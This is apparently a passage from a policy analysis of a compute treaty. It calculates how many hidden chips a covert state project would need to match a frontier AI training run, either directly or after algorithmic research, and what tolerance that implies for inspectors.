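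A project with *N* hidden H100e does *N* H100e-months of work each month, so the direct run takes *T*/*N* months and the research route takes (*R* + *T*/*g*)/*N* months. The route that needs less compute is also faster, as long as the project can keep all its chips usefully busy.

### The size of the run to match

The largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 10^21 FLOP per H100e-month, *T* is 500,000 H100e-months. A newer estimate, in Bhatia's *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (2026), puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 operations, or about a million H100e-months. According to Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’Ai?* (2026), that number also comes from Epoch AI's estimates.

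Both figures are uncertain because the companies publish almost nothing about their training runs. Epoch AI's indirect estimates can be wrong by as much as a factor of 30 (Ritchie 2026, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*), and half of all models, most of them frontier models, have no estimate. The figure for Grok 4 is also old, since the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) already quoted it in September 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, the largest run of 2026 took about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

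The companies' chip counts put some limit on the error. By Epoch AI's median estimate, SpaceXAI, which developed Grok, used about 615,000 H100e at the end of 2025. A fleet of that size could do 5 × 10^26 FLOP in under a month, but would take two years to do a run 30 times larger. According to *AI「GPT-6 Astra」は10万基以上のNVIDIA製GPUでトレーニングされていた* (ずんこ。, 2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. If each was as fast as a GB300, they amounted to 250,000 H100e and would have needed about four months to do 10^27 FLOP, a plausible length for a training run.

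### Ten thousand hidden chips

With 10,000 H100e, the direct run takes 50 months at the lower value of *T*. Few developers would attempt a run that long. Epoch AI gives economic reasons to think that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, since a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods.

Suppose the project instead does research for ten months, with 2,000 H100e running agents and 8,000 running experiments. The agents' share could support from about 2,800 agents on old chips to 46,000 on new ones. The experiments get 80,000 H100e-months, more than 50 times the total for all 36 improvements in Barnett's catalogue. The final run then uses all 10,000 H100e. If *g* is 10, that run takes five months and the whole project takes 15. If *g* is 2, the run takes 25 months and the project takes 35. If *g* is below 1.25, the project would finish sooner without the research.

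A tenfold gain in ten months would be very fast. At the threefold yearly rate that the draft treaty assumes, the whole industry would improve its methods about 2.5-fold in that time. With a 2.5-fold gain, the project would take 30 months in total.

Instead of doing its own research, the project could wait for other people's discoveries. If public methods kept improving threefold a year, it would do best to wait about 17 months and then train for 11, finishing after 28 months. That is faster than doing its own research with a gain of 2. Waiting works only under a treaty that lets other developers keep publishing, as Plan A does, because a research ban like MIRI's would leave little to copy.

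### One thousand and one hundred thousand

The same ten months of research has very different effects depending on how many chips a project has. This table assumes that every project gives a fifth of its chips to agents and the rest to experiments.

| Hidden H100e | Run to match (FLOP) | Months with known methods | Months with research, *g* = 2 | Months with research, *g* = 10 | Smallest gain that pays |
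| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 | 260 | 60 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 10^27 | 1,000 | 510 | 110 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10^26 | 50 | 35 | 15 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 10^27 | 100 | 60 | 20 | 1.11 |
| 100,000 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 | 12.5 | 10.5 | None |
| 100,000 | 10^27 | 10 | 15 | 11 | None |

With 100,000 H100e, ten months of research would take longer than doing the run without it. If more chips made research proportionally faster, the project could do the same 100,000 H100e-months of research in one month. It would then finish both the research and the run in a month and a half at *g* = 10, or three and a half months at *g* = 2. This would save at most three and a half months compared with doing the run without the research, and the project would have to come up with ideas, test them, learn from the results and confirm the best ones at scale in 30 days.

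With 1,000 H100e, the direct run takes almost 42 years, so the project depends entirely on better algorithms. Even if the research took no time, the project would need algorithms about 42 times as efficient to finish the final run within a year. With 10,000 H100e, it would need algorithms 4.2 times as efficient, and with 100,000 it would need no improvement.

The smallest project therefore needs the largest gain and has the least compute to find it. Its 800 experiment chips deliver 8,000 H100e-months in ten months. That is still five times the total in Barnett's catalogue, so the project could run many small trials. But a single large trial of 10^24 FLOP would occupy all 800 chips for more than five weeks, while the project with 8,000 experiment chips could finish it in four days.

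How much this disadvantage matters depends on whether extra agents can replace missing experiments. Suppose a project with 10,000 H100e improves its methods tenfold every ten months, at a steady rate. It should stop researching when another month of research would save less than a month of training. This happens when the final run would take about 4.3 months. The next table shows how long each project would take if it stopped researching at the best time, under two opposite assumptions about the other stocks.

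| Hidden H100e | Research equally fast with any number of chips | Research speed proportional to chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 25 months | 150 months |
| 10,000 | 15 months | 15 months |
| 100,000 | 5 months | 1.5 months |

A thousand chips can match the frontier run in about two years if agents can fully make up for the missing experiments, but they need more than 12 years if compute is the bottleneck. The two-year result is probably far too optimistic, because it requires a 115-fold gain, which would have taken the whole industry more than four years at a threefold yearly rate. With 100,000 H100e, research is nearly worthless under the first assumption, because the best plan saves only about a day compared with starting the run at once.

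### How much research a tenfold gain might take

The 15-month result for 10,000 H100e assumes that a tenfold gain takes 100,000 H100e-months of research, twice as much compute as the final run that follows. In the accounts that Denain and Wu compiled for Epoch AI, all three companies spent more than twice as much on research as on final runs. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to models released a quarter later, because companies use research compute several months before a release. The ratio therefore roughly compares final runs with the research that led to them.

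Suppose a covert project divided its compute in the same proportions. If final runs take up a share *s* of the total, the whole research route uses (*T*/*g*)/*s* of compute, which is less than the direct run uses only if *g* is greater than 1/*s*. The project would need a gain of more than 10.4 with OpenAI's share of 9.6%, more than 8.1 with Z.ai's 12.3%, and more than 4.4 with MiniMax's 22.6%.

With a tenfold gain and OpenAI's proportions, the research route would use about 520,000 H100e-months, slightly more than the direct run. With MiniMax's proportions it would use about 220,000, and the project with 10,000 H100e would take 22 months instead of 15.

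A covert project could probably be more economical than these companies. The comparison also somewhat favors the direct run, because it assumes that run needs no research. Developers normally test their methods before they commit to a large run. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, says you want to be sure the algorithm is right before the big spend. A state that planned to tie up all its hidden chips for 50 months would have even more reason to test first.

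Transformer also reports that Grok 4, despite its record amount of pretraining data, was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had. A project that only wanted Grok 4's capabilities might therefore get a useful gain by copying better methods, which would take much less research than the example assumes.

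### From months to a tolerance for missing chips

A treaty has to express its tolerance as a number of chips, so its designers also need a time limit. Let *D* be the number of months for which hidden chips could work before inspectors found them. The smallest stock that can finish in that time is

*N* = *T*/*D* with known methods, or

*N* = (*R* + *T*/*g*)/*D* with research.

If *T* = 500,000 and the limit is one year, a project using known methods needs about 41,700 H100e. A project that uses 100,000 H100e-months for research and achieves a tenfold gain needs 12,500. Even an enormous gain could not reduce this below 8,300 H100e, because the research alone would take that many chips the full year.

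A determined state could probably hide 10,000 H100e, which would be almost enough for the research route within a year but far too few for the direct run. If the chips could stay hidden for two years, the research route would need only 6,250 H100e, while the direct run would still need about 20,800. A tolerance of 10,000 H100e would then be low enough to prevent covert pretraining but too high to prevent covert research.

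At the higher value of *T*, 10^27 FLOP, the direct run needs 83,300 H100e to finish within a year, and the research route needs 16,700. Doubling the size of the run doubles the chips needed for the direct run but adds only a third to those needed for the research route, because the research takes the same amount of compute.

These figures assume 16-bit training. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) assumes that a national project could use 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization. If a covert project could do the same for all its training and research, treaty designers would have to halve every tolerance given here.

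### What changes if the assumptions fail

The following table changes one assumption at a time, starting from a tenfold gain, 100,000 H100e-months of research and a limit of one year.

| Assumption | H100e-months the project needs | Hidden H100e needed to finish within a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No research, known methods only | 500,000 | 41,700 |
| Research with a tenfold gain | 150,000 | 12,500 |
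| Research with a twofold gain | 350,000 | 29,200 |
| A tenfold gain on small models shrinks to threefold at full scale | 267,000 | 22,200 |
| Research takes at least ten months with any number of chips | 300,000 | 25,000 |
| A fifth of the training does not benefit from the gain | 240,000 | 20,000 |
| The target needs ten times the compute of the old frontier run | 600,000 | 50,000 |

If the gains found in small experiments don't fully hold at larger scale, the final run will have to be much larger than planned. With 12,500 H100e and a real gain of three, the project would finish after about 21 months instead of 12. It could reduce this risk by first running a trial a tenth as large as the final run. The trial would use 5,000 H100e-months, which would take about 12 days with 12,500 H100e but five months with 1,000. Small projects are therefore more likely to skip it.

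Gains can also grow with scale, as the transformer's did, so treaty designers should not count on them shrinking.

More chips cannot speed up all of the research, because some work has to happen in sequence. Berg and Ho note that a large increase in training compute usually requires scaling experiments and "derisking runs", smaller runs that expose problems before the main one. They suggest this may be part of why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed much more human effort than expected. If research takes at least ten months, only two months of the year remain for the final run, and the project needs 25,000 H100e to finish it in time.

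Slow research justifies a higher tolerance only if inspectors can reliably find hidden chips within about a year. With a limit of two years, the project with 6,250 H100e would spend 16 months on research anyway, so a ten-month minimum would not slow it down.

**Reinforcement learning and data generation.** After pretraining, developers usually train a model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training makes successful behaviour more likely. They may also use existing models to write training data. Both require a lot of inference, and better pretraining methods may not reduce the compute this takes.

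If a fifth of *T* goes to such work and research improves only the rest, a tenfold gain in pretraining efficiency reduces the final training to 40,000 + 100,000 = 140,000 H100e-months. That is only a 3.6-fold reduction, and even an unlimited gain could not reduce the total more than fivefold. Data generation may also need compute beyond *T*, since Denain and Wu counted synthetic data separately from final training runs. Both routes would then need more compute, and the relative advantage of research would shrink.

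This makes the project more expensive but not necessarily easier to find, because it could do much of this work at the same small, scattered sites it uses for research. If its agents found better ways to do reinforcement learning, the tolerance would move back towards 12,500.

A state might want a model more capable than any that existed when the treaty began. If training it with known methods would take ten times the compute of the old frontier run, doing so directly within a year would require about 417,000 H100e, compared with 50,000 on the research route. Research therefore reduces the number of chips needed more than eightfold, compared with just over threefold for the original target. The 500,000 H100e project in the AI Futures Project's scenario could match the old frontier in only a month, so research matters to it mainly because its target is far beyond that frontier.

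These tolerances are higher only because the target is harder. They make sense for a treaty whose parties would let a state secretly match the old frontier. If the parties fear a smaller run, research may not matter. According to Epoch AI, Grok-3 in February 2025 was the first model with an estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP, and on past trends there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. A run of that size takes no more compute than the research in the example, so the project would do better to train directly. Treaty designers therefore have to calculate the tolerance for both routes for every target they fear and use the lower one.

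The frontier also advances if other countries keep training. Under an agreement like Daley's, which only requires states to declare large runs, frontier training compute might continue to grow fivefold a year. At that rate, it would grow about 7.5-fold during the 15 months that the 10,000 H100e project needs. The project would have secretly matched a model that was already well behind, which is less of a threat than the same model would be during a complete halt.

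### Total compute and chips held at once

A project that needs 150,000 H100e-months could use 12,500 H100e for a year or 150,000 for a month. A treaty could therefore set its tolerance for unaccounted-for chips in H100e-months, so that a long-standing gap counts for more than a recent one.

The number of chips at one site also matters, because it determines whether inspectors can detect the site. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* matches a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP with 100,000 H100s, which draw 150 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites reliably detectable at 10 megawatts or more, so this one would be 15 times their threshold.

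Research reduces the required size of the site more than it reduces the total compute. A nine-month final run needs 55,600 H100e working together if it uses known methods, and 5,600 if research has made training ten times more efficient. The smaller site is below the limit for reliable detection, so the whole project could go unseen from above, although it would still use 30% as much compute as the direct run.

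A state might also do the final run in the open. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a state expelled the inspectors from a declared site of that size and started training. With known methods it would match the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in about ten days, and after a tenfold gain it could do so in one. It would need hidden chips only for the research, about 8,300 H100e for a year. The other parties would notice the expulsion immediately but would have a day to respond instead of ten.
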